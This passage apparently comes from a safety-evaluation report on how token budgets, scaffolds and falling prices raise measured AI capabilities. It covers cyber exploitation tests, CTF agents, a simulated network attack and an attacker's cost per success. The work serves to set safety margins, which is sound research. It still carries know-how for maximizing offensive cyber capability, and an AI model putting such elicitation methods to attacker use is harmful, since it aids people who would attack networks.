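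They then made many more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the scaffold. This raised the total cost from roughly $20,000 for the original benchmark run to more than $220,000. Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts, problem 126 in all four, problem 1 in two out of four, and problems 548 and 571 in one out of three each. Adamczewski and Bloom tried 56 of the other 63 problems two to five times each, for a total of 172 attempts, and none succeeded.

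Astra solved two problems every time, three some of the time and the rest never, whereas a uniform 3% chance per attempt would have scattered the successes thinly across the list. A few failures do not prove that a problem is out of reach, because Astra would fail all five attempts 59% of the time on a problem it could solve in 10% of attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the benchmark, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a batch of over 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month. Some of the problems that Astra never solved were therefore solvable, though other solvers, human or AI, may have needed abilities that Astra lacks.

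### Why a longer run can help

An agent that can check its work gains more from a longer run than from starting again. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. An agent that cannot tell whether a step worked completes all ten about once in 1,024 attempts. An agent that sees the result of each step and repeats the ones that failed needs two tries per step on average, or about 20 in total. Starting again also discards what the agent has learned, such as which approaches failed.

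*Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared best-of-N, longer reasoning without feedback, and a loop that gave the model feedback to revise with, all at equal token budgets, using Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens per task, best-of-N solved 80% of tasks and the feedback loop solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the loop solved 93% and best-of-N 78%. With 20,000 tokens, the loop solved nearly everything, while the other two methods had levelled off well below that. Fifteen tasks is a small sample and 20,000 tokens is a tiny budget by current standards, but the results match what the arithmetic predicts, which is that fresh attempts do better until the budget is large enough for a useful revision, after which feedback does better.

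Some tasks also need a minimum amount of work, and a run that stops too early cannot succeed. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each task with the time a skilled human would need. This minimum rose roughly in proportion to the human time, with a fitted exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most in a safety evaluation.

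On 500 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found only a modest correlation between experts' difficulty ratings and the tokens agents used. About 11% of the tasks that experts expected to take more than an hour used fewer tokens than the average for tasks rated under 15 minutes. AISI's comparison probably shows a clearer trend because it covers a wider range of task lengths and uses the cheapest successful run, which excludes much of the wasted compute.

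### AISI's budget sweeps

In early 2026, AISI and the company Irregular each reran some of their private cyber evaluations with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, both with some form of compaction. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Agents solved around 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did.

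AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of tokens adds the same amount, the gain is a little over five points per doubling. A developer with a danger threshold θ of 20% would clear this model if it tested with 2 million tokens, but not if it tested with 50 million and the model reached 30%. AISI acknowledges that its samples were too small to estimate true success rates precisely, and that it could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

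McFadyen and colleagues then extended the method to other fields. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 in one simple ReAct scaffold, with compaction, repeated submissions and budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. They also reused AISI's cyber results. The table shows the average gain from the top of the usual published budget range to the largest budget they tested. Its last two columns compare one run on the whole budget with ten runs on a tenth of it each, counted as a success if any run succeeds.

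| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Success in one long run | Success in ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 63% | 65% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 66% | 72% |
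| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67% | 70% |
| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50% | 78% |

The FrontierMath gain is based on only 12 problems and has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. HealthBench has a continuous score, so the last two columns count a run as a success if its best answer scored above the median for all runs.

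The small gains in software seem to conflict with AISI's own summary, which reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. AISI doesn't specify whether it means percentage points. Most of the difference arises because AISI began at 1 million tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues began at the highest budgets that public tests commonly allow. Most of the gain on software therefore comes before budgets reach 7 million to 16 million tokens, and an evaluator who stops at 1 million misses it.

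McFadyen and colleagues count a model's performance as levelled off when its score rises by less than one point for every tenfold increase in tokens. By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on AISI's cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million. They also report results for The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Three of the five models given up to 100 million tokens for it were still making progress at the limit. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seemed unable to go further, while Mythos Preview, the newest, had completed most of the steps on average.

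The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is advancing. For AISI's cyber tasks, the 80% time horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours with the same increase. Among models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the doubling time was more than a third shorter. A developer who sets a margin by extrapolating from scores at small budgets could underestimate both current capabilities and how fast they are improving.

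Larger tasks need more work, which partly explains these larger horizons. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this effect from spending more tokens per hour of human work replaced. It predicts that the length of task a given model can complete will grow in proportion to the budget at first, then much more slowly. It suggests that, in fields where answers are easy to check, doubling the horizon in the slower phase might take eight times the compute. A twentyfold budget would then lengthen the horizon twentyfold in the first phase and less than threefold in the second. AISI's sevenfold rise falls between the two, but the comparison is rough because Redwood Research uses a 50% horizon and its illustrative curves use made-up data.

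Newer models generally gain more from large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that this is mainly because newer models solve harder tasks and solve them more consistently. Savings in tokens per task were less uniform. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributed longer time horizons mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, reasoning and tool use. An agent needs these skills to benefit from a long run, so a test with a small fixed budget is likely to underestimate the newest models' abilities most.

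### One long run or several shorter ones

In the table, ten short runs do better than one long run on every benchmark, but only if there is a way to identify the successful run and the total token budget is large enough. Ten runs began to beat one at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and about 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the other three benchmarks, splitting the budget did not help until the total reached at least 5 million tokens, because each short run needed enough tokens to make progress. The newest models often did better with a single long run. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse when the budget was split ten ways.

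In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) worked out when an agent should stop and start again. They used tasks with a continuous score, such as packing shapes into a space or making a program run faster, and rated solutions on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The baseline is to make independent attempts and keep the best. If one side makes n attempts and the other makes m, each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the first side made it are n to m. Making ten times as many attempts therefore gives ten-to-one odds, or a 400-point lead, whatever the task.

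Liu and colleagues gave four coding agents, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8, 100 million tokens on each of 14 problems. At smaller budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so continuing a session was better than starting a new one. At the largest budgets, all four gained less than 400, so new attempts were the better use of tokens. On a shape-packing problem, Liu and colleagues used this crossover to predict that splitting the 100 million tokens across three sessions would work best. The three sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, equivalent to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons.

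In a comparison with past human contestants in programming contests, agents levelled off within a day, while the strongest humans kept improving for several days and overtook them. The agents therefore stopped improving because of their own limits, not because no better solutions existed.

An evaluator who measures only single long runs can find a plateau that disappears when the same tokens are split across several runs. METR saw this on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks in which agents can usually see their score as they work. The blogger joelbkr recalls in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that METR staff expected scores to plateau for models such as o1-preview. Single attempts usually did plateau, but the best score kept rising as staff added attempts. A scaffold could avoid this plateau by making several attempts in sequence and submitting the best one.

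### Cost per success

The cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Irregular proposed it to judge whether a cyber task is economically feasible for an attacker. This cost usually falls and then rises as the token limit increases.

Suppose an evaluator runs the same task 100 times and tokens cost $1 per million. With a limit of 2 million tokens per run, only two runs succeed, and the total cost is about $200, or $100 per success. With a limit of 10 million, 20 runs succeed at about $6 each and the 80 failures cost $10 each, or $46 per success. With a limit of 50 million, five more runs succeed at about $30 each, but the remaining 75 cost $50 each, and the cost per success rises to about $160. Raising the limit helps at first because runs that were on the right track can finish. Beyond some point, most of the remaining runs have made a fatal mistake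 or face a problem the model cannot solve, and the extra tokens only prolong them.

AISI and Irregular found this shape in their own data on difficult tasks, and AISI suggests using the low point to choose a budget that reveals most of a model's capability without wasting money. That budget would be too small to support a ceiling claim if the evaluator makes only one run, because in the example the success rate rises from 20% to 25% beyond the low point. An attacker who can recognise success would do better still by restarting. Five fresh runs of 10 million tokens cost no more than a single run of 50 million and, if the runs are independent, have a 67% chance of at least one success. An evaluator should therefore estimate the chance of success for a given total spend, divided into runs in the best way, and also try very long runs on tasks that short ones never solve.

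These budgets are modest. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average, and each cost less than $60. The same runs will cost less as token prices fall. Most of the cost of evaluation comes from repeating such runs over many tasks.

Average costs can also hide wide variation between tasks. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate about $10,000 per solution for Astra at the $300 limit. Across all attempts, each solved problem cost more than $44,000, because most of the extra money went to problems that Astra never solved. Yet each successful attempt at problem 74 cost between $47 and $271. An attacker who chose a task like problem 74 would pay the low price.

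### Where extra tokens add little or do harm

On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 10 million added only 0.3 points. The questions are clinical conversations, and the models had no tools to test their answers. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where agents can check their work, as in code, cyber tasks and mathematics, and less where feedback is missing, late or unreliable. McFadyen and colleagues add that limited knowledge, the automatic grader or the scaffold could also explain the plateau. Choosing the best of ten short runs still raised the success rate from 50% to 78%, but the choice depended on a grading guide written by doctors. On their own, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

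The evidence on software is mixed. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that four times the tokens barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, which agrees with the tiny gain on SWE-Bench Pro. METR ran this check because scores in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at the smaller token budget. But AISI cites MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. With up to a billion tokens, a recent model made progress there that earlier models could not, on work that would take an engineer weeks. Large token budgets may help mainly on software tasks that are large and easy to test.

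An agent can also use extra tokens unproductively. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined agents that were asked to train another model to do well on a benchmark. On a school mathematics benchmark, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's tokens, and the remaining 11 million or so added only 2.1 points. On harder benchmarks, the agents used the extra tokens to refine their original strategy and did not find a better one. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* describes a similar problem in bug fixing, where the more expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

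Longer reasoning can also lower the success rate. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent's success rate rose from 24% with a thinking budget of 256 tokens to about 32.5% with 8,192, then fell to 26% with 16,384. A drop of that size in one experiment could be partly noise. Such drops matter little for an upper bound on capability, because an attacker can choose the smaller budget, but they are a reason for evaluators to test several budgets and not only the largest.

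Some runs do badly because the agent manages its tokens poorly. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), many agents used up their 5 million tokens before they had finished. When the experimenters removed the cut-off but still stated the budget, some agents improved substantially, though most still fell short for other reasons. Agents can also stop too soon. On PostTrainBench, which gives an agent ten hours to train another model, joelbkr reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several GPT-5 coding models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. If an agent stops on its own, its performance looks flat as the limit rises until someone builds a scaffold that keeps it working.

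## Expressing the gains in training compute, money and time

The gains measured so far are in different units. Better scaffolding added 8 points to GPT-4's success rate on METR's tasks and 36 points to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, and a larger token budget made one model's time horizon about six times longer. A developer who wants a margin wide enough for a year or two of such gains can't add these figures together, because a point on one benchmark isn't equivalent to a point on another. The developer needs one unit for both the distance to the danger threshold and the expected gain. Researchers have tried training compute, money and human working time.

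### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues chose training compute because models trained with more of it tend to do better at almost everything. Their compute-equivalent gain takes four steps to calculate:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
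3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means the enhancement raised the score as much as training with five times the compute would have. The definition assumes that developers trained all the models efficiently, so that no training run with less compute would have given the same performance.

Davidson and colleagues took scores from published papers and ran no experiments. When a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it, the ratio of their training compute gave a lower bound on the gain. Otherwise they usually assumed that performance rises by the same number of points each time training compute grows by the same factor. If r times the compute adds G points, an enhancement that adds g points has a gain of r^(g/G).

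Their estimate for process-based verification is an example. A model writes many solutions to a mathematics problem, and a second model, the verifier, picks the one most likely to be correct. Developers had trained verifiers only on whether the final answer was right. In the process-based version, people marked each step of the reasoning and the verifier learned from those marks, which raised the score by about 8 points. With the older kind of verifier, a model trained with roughly 200 times the compute had scored 72%, 20 points more than the smaller model's 52%. The 8-point improvement is therefore equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

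The second example is Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), a scaffold that explores many sequences of actions and returns to the most promising. It scored 71 on a question-answering benchmark, 39 points more than the 32 scored by a simple ReAct agent. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points on the same benchmark and is commonly estimated to have used about ten times as much training compute. The formula therefore gives a gain equivalent to 10^(39/15), or about 400, times as much training compute.

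The estimate of 8 is much more reliable than the estimate of 400. An 8-point gain falls within the 20-point range that the two models cover, but a 39-point gain is far outside a range of 15, so the estimate of 400 assumes that the trend continues well beyond the data. It also depends on a guess about undisclosed training compute. If GPT-4 had used five times the compute of GPT-3.5, the estimate would be about 66, and if it had used twenty times, about 2,400. Davidson and colleagues call the figure very uncertain and claim only "more than 10" in their summary table. That lower bound comes from a programming benchmark on which GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt.

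Most of the enhancements they surveyed had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. The one-time compute needed to prepare a model to use an enhancement was usually below 1% of its training compute. But many of these enhancements change the weights, as the last column of the table shows for a selection of them.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost per answer | Effect on weights |
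|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one benchmark, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 times | none |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times | none |
| LATS agent | over 10 in programming | none | about 80 times | none |
| Verifier that rates 100 answers | over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times | trains a second model |
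| Process-based training of the verifier | about 8 in mathematics | 0.001% | no increase | trains a second model |
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on some benchmarks | 0.1% | no increase | changes them |
| Learning to use a web browser | over 13 in question answering | 0.01% | no increase | changes them |
| Training on carefully cleaned scientific texts | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | no increase | changes them |

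Only the first three rows are strictly same-weights gains, and all three cost many times more per answer. In a fourth case from the survey, a small programming model that wrote a million candidate solutions to each problem, instead of a thousand, outperformed a model with about 100 times its training compute that wrote a thousand. Using a thousand times the inference compute was therefore equivalent to using more than a hundred times the training compute, on problems that came with example tests for filtering the candidates.

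### Problems with the unit

Davidson and colleagues consider some of their estimates for Google's Minerva, a model trained further on scientific and mathematical texts, implausibly high. Using a straight-line fit, they estimated that the extra training had a gain of 1,700 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The estimate rose to 1,200,000 when the model also answered each question many times and submitted the most common answer. The formula uses the exponent g/G, so if extra training compute barely improves the baseline, G is small and even a modest enhancement gets an enormous gain. A high estimate can therefore mean that the enhancement is powerful or that extra training compute does little to improve performance on that task.

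Voting does not change the model's weights, so dividing the estimate with voting by the estimate without it gives the gain from voting alone. On MATH, voting multiplied the estimate by about 700. On GSM8K, an easier set of school mathematics problems, the estimate rose only from 5 to 6, a factor of 1.2. Because the gain from the same enhancement varied this much between benchmarks for the same family of models, a developer could not use either factor to predict the gain on a dangerous task.

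The gain is undefined for some tasks. A bare model cannot book a flight or run an experiment, whatever its size, so no value of C′ exists. This problem affects agent scaffolds most, and they also matter most for a ceiling claim. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing one scaffold with another instead, but in 2023 they found little data for doing so.

The estimated gain also depends on the choice of baseline models. The figure of "over 9" for step-by-step reasoning came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little data for its size. It was therefore weaker than a well-trained model with the same compute, so the small model with the enhancement could match it too easily. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, they got gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. The eighth gave 0.05, which wrongly implies that step-by-step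 reasoning did harm. The formula failed there because the larger model had scored worse than the smaller one, and step-by-step reasoning actually raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

Selection can push the estimates up too. Researchers who propose an enhancement tend to report the benchmarks where it does well, and are more likely to include a comparison with larger models when it makes their method look good. Davidson and colleagues also kept the highest ratio they found on each benchmark unless they had a specific reason to reject it.

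A model can use several enhancements at once, but their gains probably don't multiply. Solved examples, step-by-step reasoning and a verifier have separate gains of 26, 9 and 26, which would multiply to about 6,000. Those figures come from different benchmarks and models, and the enhancements may fix some of the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns, but few papers had reported results for enhancements both separately and combined.

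Most of the table's figures are also given as "over" some value. These lower bounds show that a margin below a certain width would be too small. A claim about the most a model can do needs an upper bound, which the survey does not provide.

### Money and human effort as alternatives

In a July note, METR (2026) reviewed ten ways to measure an agent's ability, none of which uses training compute. All ten start from the agent's score as a function of expenditure (money, tokens or time), and some also use a human's score as a function of expenditure.

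One of these measures is the amount an agent must spend to reach a fixed score. It suits ceiling claims because an evaluator can set the score at the danger threshold and compare the cost with what an attacker can afford. Suppose reaching the threshold costs $20,000 with the best known scaffold and the attacker has $1,000. The margin is then a factor of 20 in cost, and a more economical scaffold or a lower token price would reduce it. If the model never reaches the score, the evaluator knows only that the cost is higher than the largest sum tried, and the failure may be due to a small testing budget rather than a weak model.

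Another measure converts the agent's score into human effort. If an agent spends $100 and gets a score that a skilled person would reach with $400 of work, its human-equivalent expenditure is $400. If a new scaffold raises this to $1,000 for the same $100, the gain is a factor of 2.5. METR's time horizon is similar, but it uses human working time instead of money and scores each task as pass or fail. These units are easier to interpret than training compute, and they can be used for agents that have no bare-model version to compare against. They stop working when an agent beats humans at every level of spending, because no human expenditure then matches its score. METR notes that a ratio of costs at a fixed score can still be used in that case.

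Expenditure should also include everything the task requires, such as the cost of running experiments. For laboratory work, a margin measured only in token costs would be misleading.

### Yearly rates

A developer also needs to know how fast the gains accumulate, because a claim about what a released model can do may have to hold for years. Researchers working on risk assessments for open and stolen models extended the Davidson study to look for a trend in the compute-equivalent gain over time. They obtained only very rough rates of improvement and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They wanted experiments on how well enhancements combine, and direct tests of dangerous capabilities instead of an average over ordinary tasks.

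Anthropic nevertheless put a number on the rate in its responsible scaling policy of October 2024, which sets out when the company must strengthen its safeguards. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a blog post about that version, quotes the calculation. From 2018 to 2024, the compute used to train frontier models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. Better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8 a year, and post-training enhancements another factor of 3. Together these multiply to about 35 a year. Anthropic cited references for the first two factors and called the third an "informal estimate". The post's author suspects that 3 may be too high.

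These numbers convert a compute-equivalent gain into time. At 35 times a year, a gain of 8 equals about seven months of progress at the frontier, and a gain of 400 equals about 20 months. One year of post-training enhancements, at 3 times a year, equals just under four months of that progress. The policy called for a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated enhancements. At 3 times a year, six months of enhancements would amount to a factor of about 1.7.

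The factor of 3 a year is a poor guide to how much a particular released model will gain. It includes fine-tuning, which changes the weights. It also describes the frontier, where developers apply each new technique to their newest models. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more from enhancements than smaller ones, so an old model might gain less than a factor of 3 a year. It might also gain in bursts, when someone builds a scaffold that suits it. No one has measured the compute-equivalent gain of one set of weights annually for several years.

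### Cheaper tokens

As tokens get cheaper, the attacker can buy more of them with the same money, so a model can become more dangerous even if scaffolds don't improve. The size of this effect depends on how fast prices fall, and published estimates of that rate differ enormously.

In 2025, Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the score. Matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions became 40 times cheaper each year. The fastest declines were recent, and Epoch AI was less sure that they would last.

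Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on benchmarks of science, mathematics and software engineering. They give several reasons why their estimate differs from Epoch AI's. They counted the cost of running the whole benchmark, and newer reasoning models often cost less per token but use many more tokens. Their data began in April 2024 and so missed the early years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Prices still fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On the science benchmark, they fell by a factor of 31 a year in the top group and 1.7 in the bottom group.

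Epoch AI's 2026 estimates are closer to theirs. In one article, Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost falls 5 to 10 times a year. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December 2025. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold in a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the overall fall at 13 times a year.

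*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates by far the slowest price decline, using 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale built from benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The price did not decline from January to July 2026.

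Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues follow the cheapest way to reach a score, whereas Zhu's main index averages over all the models on sale. The disagreement remains even when Zhu follows only the cheapest sufficiently capable model, whose price fell 37% to 57% a year, far less than fivefold. Zhu's index gives every listing equal weight. In a check on 56 models with usage data for 2025, prices fell sevenfold a year, or about twentyfold when popular models counted for more. The estimated fall therefore depends heavily on which models and months a study covers.

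The conversion also depends on the capability scale. Zhu found signs that some benchmark questions had leaked into training data and removed six suspect benchmarks. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but the distances between them did, and this slowed the estimated price decline, by more than half in one version of the calculation. A safety margin is also a distance, so two scales that rank a pair of models in the same order can still give very different margins between either model and a threshold.

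These rates are mostly irrelevant to a claim about one released model, because they describe the falling price of a given level of capability, which people get by switching to newer models. The posted price of the same model fell only about 7% a year in Zhu's data. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found only one proprietary model whose price changed after release.

Someone who holds the weights pays for hardware instead of the developer's posted price. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the hardware cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. They attribute a further threefold annual decline to better algorithms, but part of that comes from better training data and new model designs, which cannot improve a fixed set of weights. Better software for running the same weights would also lower the cost, though the studies don't estimate its effect separately.

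### One attacker, one year after release

The attacker in the inability argument has $1,000, which buys 200 million tokens if the release-day price is $5 per million. Suppose the attacker succeeds 12% of the time with that budget, each doubling of tokens adds 5 percentage points, and the danger threshold is a 20% success rate. The table shows how the attacker would fare a year later under different price declines, with the scaffold and weights unchanged.

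| Price decline applied | Tokens for $1,000 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7% a year (same model, developer's posted price) | 215 million | 12.5% |
| 30% a year (same weights, attacker's own hardware costs) | 286 million | 14.6% |
| 5 times a year (fixed level of capability, lower estimate of Gundlach and colleagues) | 1 billion | 23.6% |
| 13 times a year (fixed level of capability, Epoch AI in 2026) | 2.6 billion | 30.5% |

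Only the first two rows apply to the released model, and in both the claim still holds after a year. A developer who took the last two rates from the headlines would wrongly conclude that it fails. Those rates matter to an attacker, who could buy a newer model, but the threat would then come from that model, and its developer's claim has to cover it. They can also affect the older model indirectly, if a scaffold gives routine work to a newer, cheaper model and uses the older model's more expensive tokens only for the hard steps.

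Better scaffolds can help this attacker more than falling prices. A scaffold that halved token use, as the better harness roughly did for GPT-6 Astra on some ARC-AGI-3 games, would have the same effect as doubling the attacker's budget, raising the success rate from 12% to 17%. If posted prices fell 7% a year, the same gain would take about ten years.

Enhancements can also cost the attacker more than they are worth. LATS used about 80 times as many tokens as a plain answer, so $1,000 would cover only one-eightieth as many attempts. The compute-equivalent gain leaves out this cost, and ignoring it is a mistake because an enhancement with a gain of 10 may be useless to an attacker with little money. Another mistake is to multiply a margin for enhancements by a separate margin for cheaper tokens. Many enhancements work by using more tokens, so this counts part of the gain twice. A developer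 can avoid both mistakes by measuring the best success rate for the attacker's total budget, then measuring it again with the larger number of tokens that the same budget should buy at the end of the period.

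## Published scores later exceeded with the same model

Outsiders have repeatedly got far more out of released models than the first published scores suggested, which is one argument for a wide safety margin. The usual examples vary in quality, because many compare a new agent on a new model with an old score from an older model. An example counts below only if both results came from the same weights, whoever published the first score presented it as a measure of what the model could do, and the gain came from the scaffold, tools or budget. The evidence is stronger if the later team also reran the original test and got roughly the original score, because a developer can change the model behind an unchanged name.

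### Project Naptime and Meta's cyber tests

In April 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that includes exploiting memory errors in small, artificially generated programs. A score of 1 means the model passed a test, and lower scores mean partial success. Meta concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

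Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, ran GPT-4 Turbo on the same tests in a scaffold called Naptime. Meta's prompt had given the model a whole source file and asked for only an answer, without reasoning. Naptime let the model reason, browse the code, run scripts, use a debugger and submit answers to an automatic checker, in up to 16 steps. On the buffer overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from Meta's 0.05 to 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten. Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's prompt and got 0.02, so the model had probably not improved in the meantime. Running that prompt 20 times raised the score only to 0.20, so most of the gain came from the scaffold, not the extra attempts.

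Glazunov and Brand announced a rise from 0.24 to 0.76 in the other category, advanced memory corruption. According to Meta's scores, listed in *exploit tests*, the 0.24 was Mistral Small's, and GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.16. Part of the gain came from changes to the test. Glazunov and Brand had added a program that detects crashes more reliably, which alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt to 0.32. Some tests also had an unintended easy solution.

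With the easy solution removed and the better crash detection used in both set-ups, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 with Meta's prompt and 0.32 in Naptime when it had one attempt. With 20 attempts, it scored 0.32 with Meta's prompt and 0.55 in Naptime. The scaffold therefore added 0.06 with one attempt and 0.23 with 20, much less than the 0.60 gap between Meta's original figure for the model and the best Naptime score.

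The new scores could be exceeded too. Neither Meta's prompt nor Naptime's stated that the buffer overflow tests required the model to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying so, the score of a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

They did not dispute Meta's wider judgement about attack and defence, and thought models still needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully affect the daily work of security researchers. That November, Project Zero used a system based on Gemini 1.5 Pro to find an unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time for it to be fixed before release (Willison, 2024, *1st November 2024*). This result doesn't meet the standard because Meta had not tested Gemini 1.5 Pro.

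### Palisade's plain agents

InterCode-CTF is a set of high-school hacking exercises in which the solver has to find a hidden string. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (December 2024) that a simple agent solved 95% of the tasks they used. Earlier results were 29%, 40% and 72%, and the team concluded that previous studies had missed much of what models could do.

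Those comparisons mix different models. The 29% was Google DeepMind's score for Gemini 1.0, and the 40% was GPT-4's score. Palisade's best agent used GPT-4o to act and o1-preview to plan. The three earlier teams also used different numbers of tasks.

The gain for GPT-4o alone is still large. It solved 26 of 85 tasks with one attempt in the benchmark's default scaffold, which allowed ten actions, showed the model only the last five and cut every output to 500 characters. With longer runs, more tools, a planning step and five attempts, it solved 79. But the 26 was Palisade's own starting point, and nobody had offered it as a measure of GPT-4o's ability, so this comparison doesn't meet the standard.

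The gain for GPT-4 was smaller, but it came with the same model. In 2023, the benchmark's creators reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks. Palisade later removed 15 tasks, mostly because they needed web resources that were unavailable. On the remaining 85, GPT-4 again solved 40 with a single attempt, and it solved 53 with ten attempts.

Some of these gains may come from memorized answers. An agent based on an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sometimes submitted the hidden strings of unrelated tasks when it got stuck, and Turtayev and colleagues think OpenAI's training data probably included part of the benchmark. They also improved their agent over several weeks on the same tasks they reported results for, which could have overfitted it to those tasks.

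### Gemini 2.5 Pro at the Mathematical Olympiad

Both earlier cases began with a crude test, but the first score for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) took much more effort. IMO contestants write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested six models in *MathArena* immediately after the problems came out. Each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose one by judging them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and human experts graded the winner. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.3 points out of 42 over four runs, short of the 19 needed for a bronze medal. One judge looked at some of the unselected solutions and estimated that the models would probably have scored below 10% without the tournament.

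In the same month, Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, reported that the same model solved five of the six problems without any tools. In their scaffold, Gemini writes a solution and tries to improve it in a second pass. A separate prompt then makes it act as a strict examiner and list every error and gap, and the model revises the proof in response. The loop continues until the proof passes five examinations or the scaffold ends the attempt. Huang and Yang attribute much of the gain to getting around the limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens per request. Gemini almost always used all of these tokens on its first try, and each later pass gave it a new allotment.

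The two results are not fully comparable. MathArena reported an average over four runs, whereas Huang and Yang ran their procedure an unstated number of times to get a correct solution. Their first version hinted that the model should use induction on one problem and analytic geometry on another. They later solved both without hints, using more compute. They published every proof, but Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) pointed out in August that nobody had preregistered or independently verified the result. Huang and Yang also give the success rate as 85.7%, although five out of six is 83.3%.

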